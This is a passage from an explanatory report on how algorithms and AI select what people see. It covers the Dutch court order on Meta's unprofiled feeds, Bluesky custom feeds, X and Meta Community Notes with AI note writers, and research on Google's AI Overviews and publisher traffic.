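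Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. It left about 4% of users on the old design until mid-March, citing bugs and other technical problems. Shortly before the appeal hearing, it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

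The group didn't win everything. The appeal judges rejected its complaint that Instagram hid the choice behind a small arrow, because they thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. The group also objected that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost some of the app's functions, but the judges did not rule on this because the group had never based a claim on it.

Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) describes months of testing the apps. The group found this difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different designs to different users. By August the group thought Meta was complying with all the orders, though it still questioned whether Meta had done so on time.

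Dutch users can now choose a feed and keep it, but this may not last. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, and a ruling for Meta could bring back the old design. Users elsewhere in the EU don't benefit from the order. By the end of July 2026, the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, had not explained in detail what an easily accessible choice should look like. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, is trying to extend the principle. It has filed a complaint against YouTube, arguing that Article 27's requirement of easy access also covers the unprofiled option in Article 38.

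### How many people want an unprofiled feed

The Dutch order will affect few people's feeds if hardly anyone uses the option. In *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. Germans, people who worried about privacy and people who knew more about how recommendations work were more likely to want to opt out.

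Saying this in a survey is easier than changing a setting, but the X experiment provides some evidence of actual behaviour. Before it began, 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed, although the ranked feed was the default. All were active American users of X, which many people use for news, so the proportion may well be lower on Instagram or TikTok. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to help find out how often people switch to unprofiled feeds.

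Even if a fifth of users switched, most would stay with the default, as most people did when researchers made them choose a search engine. Some of them surely prefer the ranked feed. The X experiment suggests that people who switch after years of ranked recommendations may keep many of the ranking's effects through the accounts they follow. Making the choice before following anyone might therefore have more effect than making it later, but none of these experiments tested that.

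### Feeds made by Bluesky users

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, gives people more than two options. Anyone with the necessary skills or tools can create a feed, and others can pin it to the top of their app. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains how this works using a feed its research team built. When someone opens the feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to a separate service called a feed generator, which applies the feed creator's rule and returns a list of posts for Bluesky to display. The Paper Skygest feed shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first.

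This separates the network from the ranking, so someone who dislikes a feed can replace it without leaving the network or losing their contacts. Users don't have to write the ranking rules themselves, which would be too much work for most.

Feed creators are gatekeepers too. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) draws on an analysis of all of Bluesky's public custom feeds and interviews with 24 people who make them, for communities ranging from anime fans to scientists and journalists. Some creators had built their own systems, while others relied on tools from outside developers. A reader may therefore depend on a creator who depends on a toolmaker, and either could stop maintaining the service. But a creator has much less power than Facebook's engineers, because readers can easily switch to another feed.

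User control may also affect platforms' liability. Earlier in 2026 the EU's highest court set out a test for when companies are liable for content their algorithms distribute. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, reports that a German court has since named Bluesky and Mastodon, another open network, as examples of services that could keep the legal protection for companies that merely host other people's posts. Hof says the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but finds its reasoning about user control promising. If other courts adopt that reasoning, platforms will have a legal incentive to offer more than the single unprofiled feed Article 38 requires.

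## Community Notes: crowd judgement selected by an algorithm

Community Notes is a program on X in which users write short corrections to other people's posts and rate one another's corrections. An algorithm displays the notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree with one another. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta adopted a version in 2025. The program brings some human judgement back into the feed by letting users decide which corrections appear under posts, but software still determines which posts people see.

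By September 2026, X's own AI accounts were writing more than half of the notes that X displayed.

### From a proposed note to a displayed one

A note goes through four steps:

1. A contributor writes a note on a post that seems misleading and links to a source. Other users can request a note.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. The algorithm turns the ratings into a score.
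4. If the score is high enough, X shows the note to everyone under the post. If it is very low, X marks the note as not helpful. Otherwise the note waits for more ratings.

At first, Twitter picked notes by a simple rule: at least 84% of the ratings had to be "helpful". One large group could meet that rule without anyone else's support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. Their model predicts how each rater will rate each note:

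predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The global mean μ reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term i(rater) reflects how generous this particular rater is. The two f terms represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The algorithm estimates these factors from past ratings, without data on what raters believe. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

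The note term i(note) is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint. In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if this term was at least 0.40 and marked the note as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. The model fits all the terms together to predict ratings as accurately as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ and the i terms is five times the penalty on the factors, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to the note.

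Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have −1, and μ plus the rater term is 0.25 for everyone.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from the larger side | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| "Helpful" from the smaller side | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall approval | 84% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For P, the average rating is 1 on the larger side and 0.2 on the smaller, so 0.25 + i + f = 1 and 0.25 + i − f = 0.2, which gives i = 0.35 and f = 0.40. For Q, both sides average 0.7, so f is zero and i is 0.45. The penalties barely change these numbers when a note has 100 ratings. Under the old rule, P would have narrowly qualified and Q would have failed, but under the new one only Q appears. In this simplified case, the model in effect averages the two sides' approval, 60% for P and 70% for Q, regardless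 of how many raters each side has.

Twitter ran the model twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. This excluded about half of all raters and ratings. The filter reduces the influence of careless or malicious raters, but it presumably also removes some who were right when most others were wrong.

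X publishes the algorithm's code and the anonymised ratings, so outsiders can check its verdicts.

### Accuracy and resharing

Agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee that a note is true. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a paper by Miller, Baxter and their colleagues on X's Community Notes team. Vaccine claims can usually be checked against well-established sources, so notes about breaking news may be less accurate.

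Notes also seem to change what readers believe. In December 2021, Twitter surveyed 7,387 users, showing some of them misleading tweets alone and others the same tweets with notes. Notes picked by the new kind of model made people 41% less likely to agree with a tweet, compared with 22% for notes that met the 84% rule. Twitter used these results to choose its final algorithm, and choosing the best performer of several tends to exaggerate its advantage. In a second survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, notes picked by the chosen algorithm made people 26% less likely to agree, which is probably the fairer estimate.

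The notes did not significantly change whether people called a tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted that a specific claim was wrong but still felt the tweet expressed a larger truth.

In randomised tests during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Later studies by outside researchers, which Miller and colleagues also cite, found larger effects, though the studies measured different things. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

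### Late notes and missing notes

A note can't prevent sharing that happens before it appears. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covered September 2025 to March 2026 and found that notes that got a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also found that notes were slow to appear and reported that X had begun testing a new way of scoring them in November 2025.

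Most notes never get a verdict. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% are still waiting for ratings and that this share has been fairly stable for three years. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the waiting notes had fewer. The scoring makes this worse. The penalty on the note term stays the same however many ratings a note has, so a note with few ratings can't easily overcome it, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

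Other notes have plenty of ratings but not enough agreement. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer had posted screenshots of the Associated Press (AP) website while AP was updating its totals, and Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the allegations. California's governor, AP and law enforcement officials disputed them. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none passed the rating process.

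This is the most serious weakness of ranking by agreement, because corrections matter most for false claims that one side badly wants to believe. The system's defenders can reply that the same requirement makes displayed notes credible. DiResta has supported the idea since 2022, arguing that a crowd's correction can persuade people who distrust official institutions. The surveys offer some support. Republicans found the model's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three. Wojcik and colleagues also deliberately chose to miss some good notes rather than display bad ones. But readers can't tell whether a post has no note because it is true or because raters were divided.

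Organised groups can exploit the need for agreement. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy gained "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The account that had made the claim then asked its 160,000 or so Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and the note lost its status within about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers were responsible, but reporters found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and another. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticises the model for giving all raters equal influence after adjusting for their viewpoints. It proposes a version that also accounts for how well raters respond to a note's quality, which the researchers expect to be harder to manipulate.

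### Meta's version

In 2025 Meta introduced Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States and ended its American partnership with professional fact-checkers. Like X, Meta displays a note only if people who have disagreed with each other in the past find it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors' ratings start to count after they have rated ten notes, and a displayed note doesn't reduce how widely Meta shows the post. Meta says the community decides "what gets rated or written", but Meta decides how much agreement a note needs.

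Volunteers and professionals check different things. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that Agence France-Presse's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its program was still young and that it labelled twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers had. Both claims can be true, because a program can label more posts and still miss most of the falsehoods that professionals consider worth checking.

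*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 displayed notes from the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. But some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let professional fact-checkers flag.

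Mantzarlis had to collect the notes from a data feed behind a public page that links to only about 40 of them at a time. In March 2026 the Oversight Board said Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's. By November Meta had not done so and would not comment on its plans. Outsiders therefore can't check how Meta's algorithm treats the notes that don't appear. In September 2026 Meta began testing the program in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to phase out professional fact-checkers if the tests go well.

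### AI writers

X announced in July 2025 that it would let people connect AI note writers to Community Notes. The company said "Humans still in charge", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. X accepted the first AI writers in September. A new AI writer has to submit 50 trial notes, and software checks them for working links, abuse and opinion. It may then propose about ten notes a day, rising to 500 if raters find enough of them helpful. X labels these notes as AI-written, and people rate them like any others.

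AI writers' share of displayed notes grew quickly:

| Period | Writers | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | about 14% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 52% |
| September 2026 | X's own AI writer, using six accounts | 55% |

The first figure comes from Columbia Journalism Review, the May figure from Indicator, the June figure from Miller and colleagues, and the last from DiResta. The 14% is calculated from R Street's data. The rows don't all cover the same writers, but the trend is clear.

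Part of the explanation is that raters like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes had usually arrived later and so received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. Raters' comments suggested that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. None of this measures accuracy directly, and raters might also give a high score to a fluent note that contains an error.

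The other part of the explanation is X itself. In May, Indicator described the AI writers as belonging to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. The paper by Miller and colleagues, published in September, and X's accompanying code and posts revealed that X was running most of them. Its system, the Community Writer, works like this:

1. It collects posts that users have asked X to check, or have questioned in other ways.
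2. A model predicts which of these posts could get a displayed note, and the system drops most of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok, X's AI model, research each remaining post and draft notes. X trained one of them on what raters had found helpful before.
4. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
5. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it is likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

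In June 2026 this produced about 240,000 drafts, 40,000 proposed notes and 3,600 displayed notes. The Community Writer accounted for 52% of displayed notes but used only 22% of all ratings, which is important because most notes are waiting for raters.

DiResta argues that X set up Community Notes to give its users power and has now taken much of it back. Miller and colleagues reply that X's own AI, the Community Writer, follows the same rules as outside AI writers, and that users still decide which notes appear. DiResta accepts that raters keep a veto. But X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay, and few volunteers could afford to generate 240,000 drafts a month. About 9% of the Community Writer's notes are displayed, which is roughly the same rate as other leading AI writers and lower than some of the most prolific human writers. Its dominance therefore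 seems to come more from scale and speed than from better notes.

### What people still do

People were writing fewer Community Notes even before AI writers joined. According to Indicator (2025), contributors wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4%. Japan was an exception, with 8% more contributors. AI writers joined in September 2025, so they can't have caused most of the decline.

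Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if X's own accounts wrote 55% of the notes displayed at the end of that period, people wrote at most 45%, and the daily number of displayed notes written by people fell by about a sixth over the year.

Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. Miller and colleagues take the first figure to mean that human contributors saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some may instead have stopped trying, since X's AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. Losing human writers would matter because they cover posts that AI misses. The largest collection of posts gathered by X's system included 73% of those with successful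 human notes, but this fell to 56% when the system filtered the collection for the most promising posts.

In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and the largest improvements came from suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. But X displayed fewer of these notes than of those written by people alone or by AI alone, mainly because too few contributors took part.

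People also do most of the original reporting that the notes rely on. DiResta's AI writer often can't read official election websites because many of them block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a local reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information.

The work left to humans is mainly the requests, the reporting and the final vote. The vote gives them real control, because a note can't appear unless enough people with different views support it. But like the Ohio editors choosing from an agency's mix, raters can pick only from what they are offered, and X now supplies 41% of all proposed notes. X also predicts how raters would vote on its drafts and uses those predictions to decide which drafts they see.

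Raters have more leverage than Google's searchers because they know that the system depends on their ratings and that no note would appear if they stopped rating. That leverage lasts as long as X requires a live vote. X already has models that predict the vote's result, and only its own rules prevent it from using them to display notes without a vote.

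## AI answers in Google Search

An AI Overview is a short text that a language model writes in reply to a search, and Google usually places it above the links. AI Mode replaces the usual results page with a conversation, in which people read a written answer with links and can ask follow-up questions. Google's AI answers don't need approval from human raters, unlike the AI-written notes on X.

Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024, and they now reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by May 2026, a year after its debut, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*.

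Wire editors cut stories and search engines ranked pages, but people still read words written by a reporter or a website's author. For an AI answer, Google's model generates new text, selecting facts from other people's pages and rephrasing them.

### How Google makes an answer

Google's guides for website owners outline the process, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) added detail in its remedies ruling in *United States v. Google*. Every step involves some selection that the reader can't see:

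| Step | What happens | What the reader doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google's software decides whether a search gets an overview | The exact criteria |
| Query fan-out | The model writes several related searches | Those searches |
| Retrieval | Google's search systems find pages for all of them | Pages they ranked too low to use |
| Grounding | Google supplies text from the retrieved pages to the model | Which passages it supplied |
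| Generation | The model writes the answer | Facts and disagreements it left out |
| Citation | Google adds links to supporting pages | Any retrieved pages that got no link |

Google's example of query fan-out is a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. These extra searches influence the answer before the model writes it, because a method that none of them finds is unlikely to appear.

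Grounding addresses two weaknesses of language models. A model has no information about events after its training, and retraining it takes weeks or months. It can also hallucinate, or produce statements that sound plausible but are false. Retrieved pages give it current facts and reduce its errors.

But AI Overviews may draw on worse results than an ordinary Google search. The court found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which is faster than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but produces lower-quality results. AI Overviews run on a version of Gemini, so they probably use FastSearch too.

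The written answer can also hide disagreement between its sources. One overview dated *Good Grief*, the first film Dan Levy directed, to 2024. It cited a Netflix page that gave that year, but also a page from *The Hollywood Reporter* that gave 2023. A reader comparing the two pages could have noticed the conflict. A model can hide a more serious dispute in the same way.

How often people get an AI overview depends on what they search for. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Only 13.7% produced an overview, but half of all the searches were about sports. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. It was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive subjects, but it doesn't publish a list of those subjects or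 the thresholds it uses.

### Agents that search in the background

In May 2026 Google announced "information agents", which keep searching after the user has stopped. Someone looking for a flat describes what they want once, and the agent then monitors websites, news, social media posts and Google's own data around the clock and sends a written update when it finds a relevant change. Google said that paying subscribers would get the agents that summer. AI Nexus Daily's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026), which relays a report by 9to5Google, says that subscribers to the most expensive plan began to get them in June.

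Google also lets users ask a follow-up question directly from an overview, which takes them into AI Mode. Other agents will book services and phone businesses for users.

An overview answers a question someone has just asked. An information agent also determines which developments are worth mentioning to its user and when to mention them. Mr. Gates made the same judgements when he held back a story to wait for a fuller version, but each of his decisions applied to a whole city.

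### Hiding overviews from searchers

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how overviews affect clicks. Working without Google's cooperation, they recruited Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the first survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers excluded 19 people who worked as quality raters for Google because their searches weren't typical.

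The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group used Google as normal. For the second group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the third group to AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

The April 2026 draft gives these results for all searches:

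| | Normal Google | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 396 | 374 | 295 |
| Clicks on unpaid links to other websites, per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches with no such click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Google chose to show an overview on about 42% of searches. The extension recorded this choice even when it hid the overview, so the researchers could compare similar searches in the first two groups. On these searches, people clicked on 0.38 links on average when they saw the overview and 0.61 when they didn't. Across all searches, overviews therefore reduced clicks to other websites by roughly ten per 100 searches, or about a sixth. The gap in the table is slightly larger because it also includes a difference on searches where Google chose not to show an overview, which was small enough to be chance.

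In June, Agarwal and Sen revised their estimates slightly. They now report that an overview cuts clicks by 39.8% and raises the number of searches without a click by 34.5%.

Two checks suggest that the overviews caused the drop. When Google produced no overview for a search, the first two groups clicked about equally often. The researchers also swapped these groups' treatments after the first two weeks, and hiding the overviews increased clicks again. About 60% of participants had kept the extension by then, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

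Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. Hiding it there raised clicks by 88%, while hiding one lower down made no difference. However, Google chooses the position, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways. The first ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. Earlier experiments had shown how much traffic that position attracts, and Google now often puts its own text above it.

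Overviews didn't measurably reduce clicks on advertisements, so Google seems to have kept its advertising income while other websites lost visitors. Participants clicked on very few advertisements, though, so the experiment could have missed a small change.

### Satisfaction and the quality of clicks

Google argues that websites lose only visits of little value. Its *AI features and your website* says that people who click from a results page with an overview are more likely to spend longer on the site. The June revision tested this by measuring how long people stayed on a page, how often they left within ten seconds and how often they used the back button to return to the results. None of these differed between people who saw overviews and people who didn't.

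People with and without overviews also gave almost identical ratings, averaging about four out of five, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal warned that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the end of two weeks. An answer that saves a click probably does save some effort.

Liz Reid, a Google vice president, testified in court that people who use overviews search more and are more satisfied, and that American searches had grown by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced overviews. The experiment found no change in the number of searches, but this doesn't refute Reid's figure. The average participant with normal Google made 98 searches in two weeks, so a 2% change would be about two searches, far too few for a study of this size to detect. However, people who choose to use overviews may have searched more anyway, a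 problem the experiment avoided by assigning participants at random.

According to PPC Land, participants sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower than the normal group did, and ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. Many removed the extension or installed another that restored plain web results, so Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the study as exploratory. The people who stayed probably minded AI Mode less than those who left, so average dissatisfaction may have been greater than measured. But the extension sent people to AI Mode even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website, and people who choose it for a complicated question may like it much more.

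### Pew's browsing data and industry figures

A 2025 Pew Research Center study had already found that people clicked less often on search pages with AI summaries. Pew analysed the browsing of nearly 900 American adults, according to Tech Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half*. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

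Google accused Pew of using "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pew's comparison does have a weakness, since Google shows overviews for particular kinds of searches, which might get fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that this matters less than one might expect. When the extension hid overviews, people clicked on almost as many links in searches that would have had one (0.61 per search) as in other searches (0.66). Pew's participants may have searched differently, but its estimate of the drop in clicks (about 47%) is close to the experiment's.

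Industry data don't show the losses levelling off. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs, a search data company, estimated in April 2025 that overviews cut clicks on the top-ranking page by 34.5%, and that its estimate had risen to 58% by February 2026. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the click rate for unpaid results on searches with overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 across 42 client organisations. Unlike in the experiment, clicks on advertisements also fell, by 68%. Chatbot use grew over the same period, among other changes, so these figures can't isolate the effect of overviews.

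Some websites have fared much worse than the average. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that lost 90% of its traffic after Google introduced overviews and has since closed. They also cite a trade association's survey of large publishers, which found that visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with the year before.

*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece by a critic of Google, notes that Liz Reid, the company's head of search, said in 2025 that total clicks were stable but published no data. Her claim could be true if people searched more but clicked less per search. At the rates in the April draft, though, searches would have to rise by almost a fifth to make up for the lost clicks, far more than the growth Reid described. Overviews were probably less common in 2025, so a smaller rise would have been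 enough then.

### Whether the sources support the answers

Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, which became a trial exhibit, says the overviews are "built to only surface information that is backed up by top web ...". Xu and colleagues tested both parts of this statement. A language model split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each one against the pages the overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

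| Do the cited pages support the claim? | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Yes, directly | 84.6% |
| Yes, but only loosely | 4.4% |
| The pages disagree | 1.4% |
| No, a page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |

In total, 11% of the claims lacked proper support. One overview described Artemis II, a crewed space mission, as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. A reader would have to open that page to discover the mistake.

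The 11% figure is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused further false alarms, because the websites had updated them before the researchers collected the pages.

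The study also measures how faithfully overviews follow their sources, which is different from how accurate they are. A model can add a correct fact from its training that none of the cited pages mentions, or repeat a cited page's error.

Checking whether sources support each claim also misses what an answer leaves out. Of the subjects Xu and colleagues examined, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. But *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit of overviews about baby care and pregnancy that found the vast majority omitted basic medical safeguards. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the same subject using 1,508 real searches and called for stronger quality controls.

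### Which websites Google cites

The second part of Google's statement, about "top web results", is less well supported. On average, 29.8% of the websites that an overview cited didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search. Query fan-out may explain much of this, since the model also uses pages found through searches that the user didn't make.

Xu and colleagues measured websites' credibility with a score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings. Cited websites missing from the first page of results scored slightly higher than those on it, and far fewer of them were social media. Overall, the cited websites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page.

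However, most people don't read the whole first page. The top three results scored 0.75 for credibility, and the overviews scored 0.74 on the same searches. Overviews therefore draw on sources about as credible as the ones people would probably have clicked.

Overviews' citations were also spread more widely than first-page links. The ten most common websites received 30% of citations but 55% of first-page links. YouTube, Wikipedia and Facebook received the most citations. This gives some support to Google's claim that AI answers help people find a wider range of websites, but a citation brings few visitors. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside overviews accounted for only 7% or 8% of clicks.

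According to an internal Google document from the antitrust case, a page gets more clicks as a link in an overview than it would as an ordinary result for the same search. This is compatible with the experiment, because a cited page can get more clicks than the results below it while websites as a group lose visitors. The extra clicks also give each website a reason to want a citation, even if all websites would be better off without overviews.

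### How an answer's wording affects opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether a summary can change people's minds. They showed 2,004 people mock results pages about four publicly debated health issues. A control group saw no AI summary. The others saw a summary, placed at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either benefits or harms.

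Summaries about benefits made people's attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations compared with the control group, and summaries about harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Only the summaries about harms had a clear effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than those in the middle, but did not have more influence on intentions or support for policies. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, much as search rankings did in Epstein and Robertson's experiments.

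The summaries in this experiment were deliberately one-sided, whereas a real overview may present both sides. The results suggest that a slant in Google's answers would matter even if nobody intended it, but they don't show that such a slant exists. Different newspapers' biases may partly cancel out, but one company's models produce answers for 2.5 billion people, so a consistent bias could influence many of them in the same direction.

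### Writing for AI readers

Kulveit and colleagues expected some creators to start writing for AI systems. This is already a business, with names such as "generative engine optimization". Practitioners advise splitting pages into small pieces that a model can easily use, rewriting text in a style meant for AI and adding a file called llms.txt that describes a website for language models.

Google tells website owners to ignore all three. It says its search systems don't use llms.txt and can find the relevant part of a long page without help. It also warns against creating a separate page for every search the model might make, which breaks its spam rules if the purpose is to manipulate answers. It recommends publishing first-hand knowledge that a model couldn't easily produce. Its example is a homebuyer's account of skipping an inspection and looking inside the sewer line, rather than a list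 of seven tips for first-time buyers.

This guidance shows that enough people are trying these techniques for Google to discourage them, but it doesn't show how many people are trying them or whether they work. Google has its own reason to discourage attempts to influence its answers. Like the journalists who developed folk theories about Facebook's feed, website owners have to guess what the system favours and can't check Google's advice against its code.

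The same guide does direct website owners with time to spare to advice on making their sites easier for AI agents to use. These agents may examine screenshots or a page's underlying structure to compare products or make bookings. Google also offers a report on how a website performs in its AI features.

The incentive to write for AI depends on how a website makes money. A hotel benefits when an answer recommends it, even if the traveller never visits its website, but a newspaper that relies on advertising or subscriptions needs people to visit its site. Xu and colleagues found display advertisements on at least half of the pages that overviews cited, so many of Google's sources lose income when readers stop at the answer. If writing for AI becomes worthwhile, it may favour businesses with something to sell over news publishers.

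### Who controls an AI answer

Google controls selection by training the model and setting the rules for when an overview appears. Its selection rule is even harder to inspect than Facebook's, because Facebook employees had at least chosen and written down the weights in its rule. A language model predicts each word using billions of numbers learned in training, and those numbers don't show why it included one fact and left out another.

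Readers can check an AI Overview's answer more easily than the rule that produced it. The overview links to its sources, whereas a ranked feed gives no evidence for its choices. But few people seem to follow those links, according to Pew's data. Researchers can check answers on everyone's behalf, though Xu and colleagues had to build their own software to collect 40 days of answers from one location.

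Google's AI answers are difficult to avoid. Participants in the AI Mode group got plain web results back by installing an extension, which most users would not think to do. Switching search engines also removes Google's overviews, but Bing has its own AI summaries.

The answers still depend on people who write web pages and, less directly, on people who click on results. Each search that ends at an overview gives Google one less click to learn from. Google may learn from follow-up questions instead, in which case searchers will keep training the system without choosing between websites.

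A single writer has little leverage over Google, because Google can draw on so many others. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study cited about 7,500 websites, more than half of them only once. Writers are in a similar position to the local newspapers that supplied AP. Agarwal and Sen point out that the answers could get worse if many good publishers withheld their work. Regulators have begun to consider ways for publishers to refuse the use of their work in these answers, but a publisher that refuses alone can still lose visitors to an overview written from other people's pages.

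## Giving publishers a say: news payment laws and the UK order of 2026

For more than a decade, publishers have tried to make search engines and social networks pay for news, or at least to win the right to withhold it. They bargain from a weak position because each publisher needs Google or Facebook more than either company needs any one publisher.

A new German law let press publishers charge for excerpts of their articles, so in 2014 the German publisher Axel Springer stopped Google from showing excerpts from four of its websites as a test. Within two weeks, the sites' traffic from Google's search results had fallen by about 40% and from Google News by about 80%. Springer then let Google show the excerpts for free again.

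Spain, Australia and Canada passed laws to strengthen publishers' position. Britain instead issued an order that lets publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers while staying in its ordinary search results. Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026.

### Spain's levy

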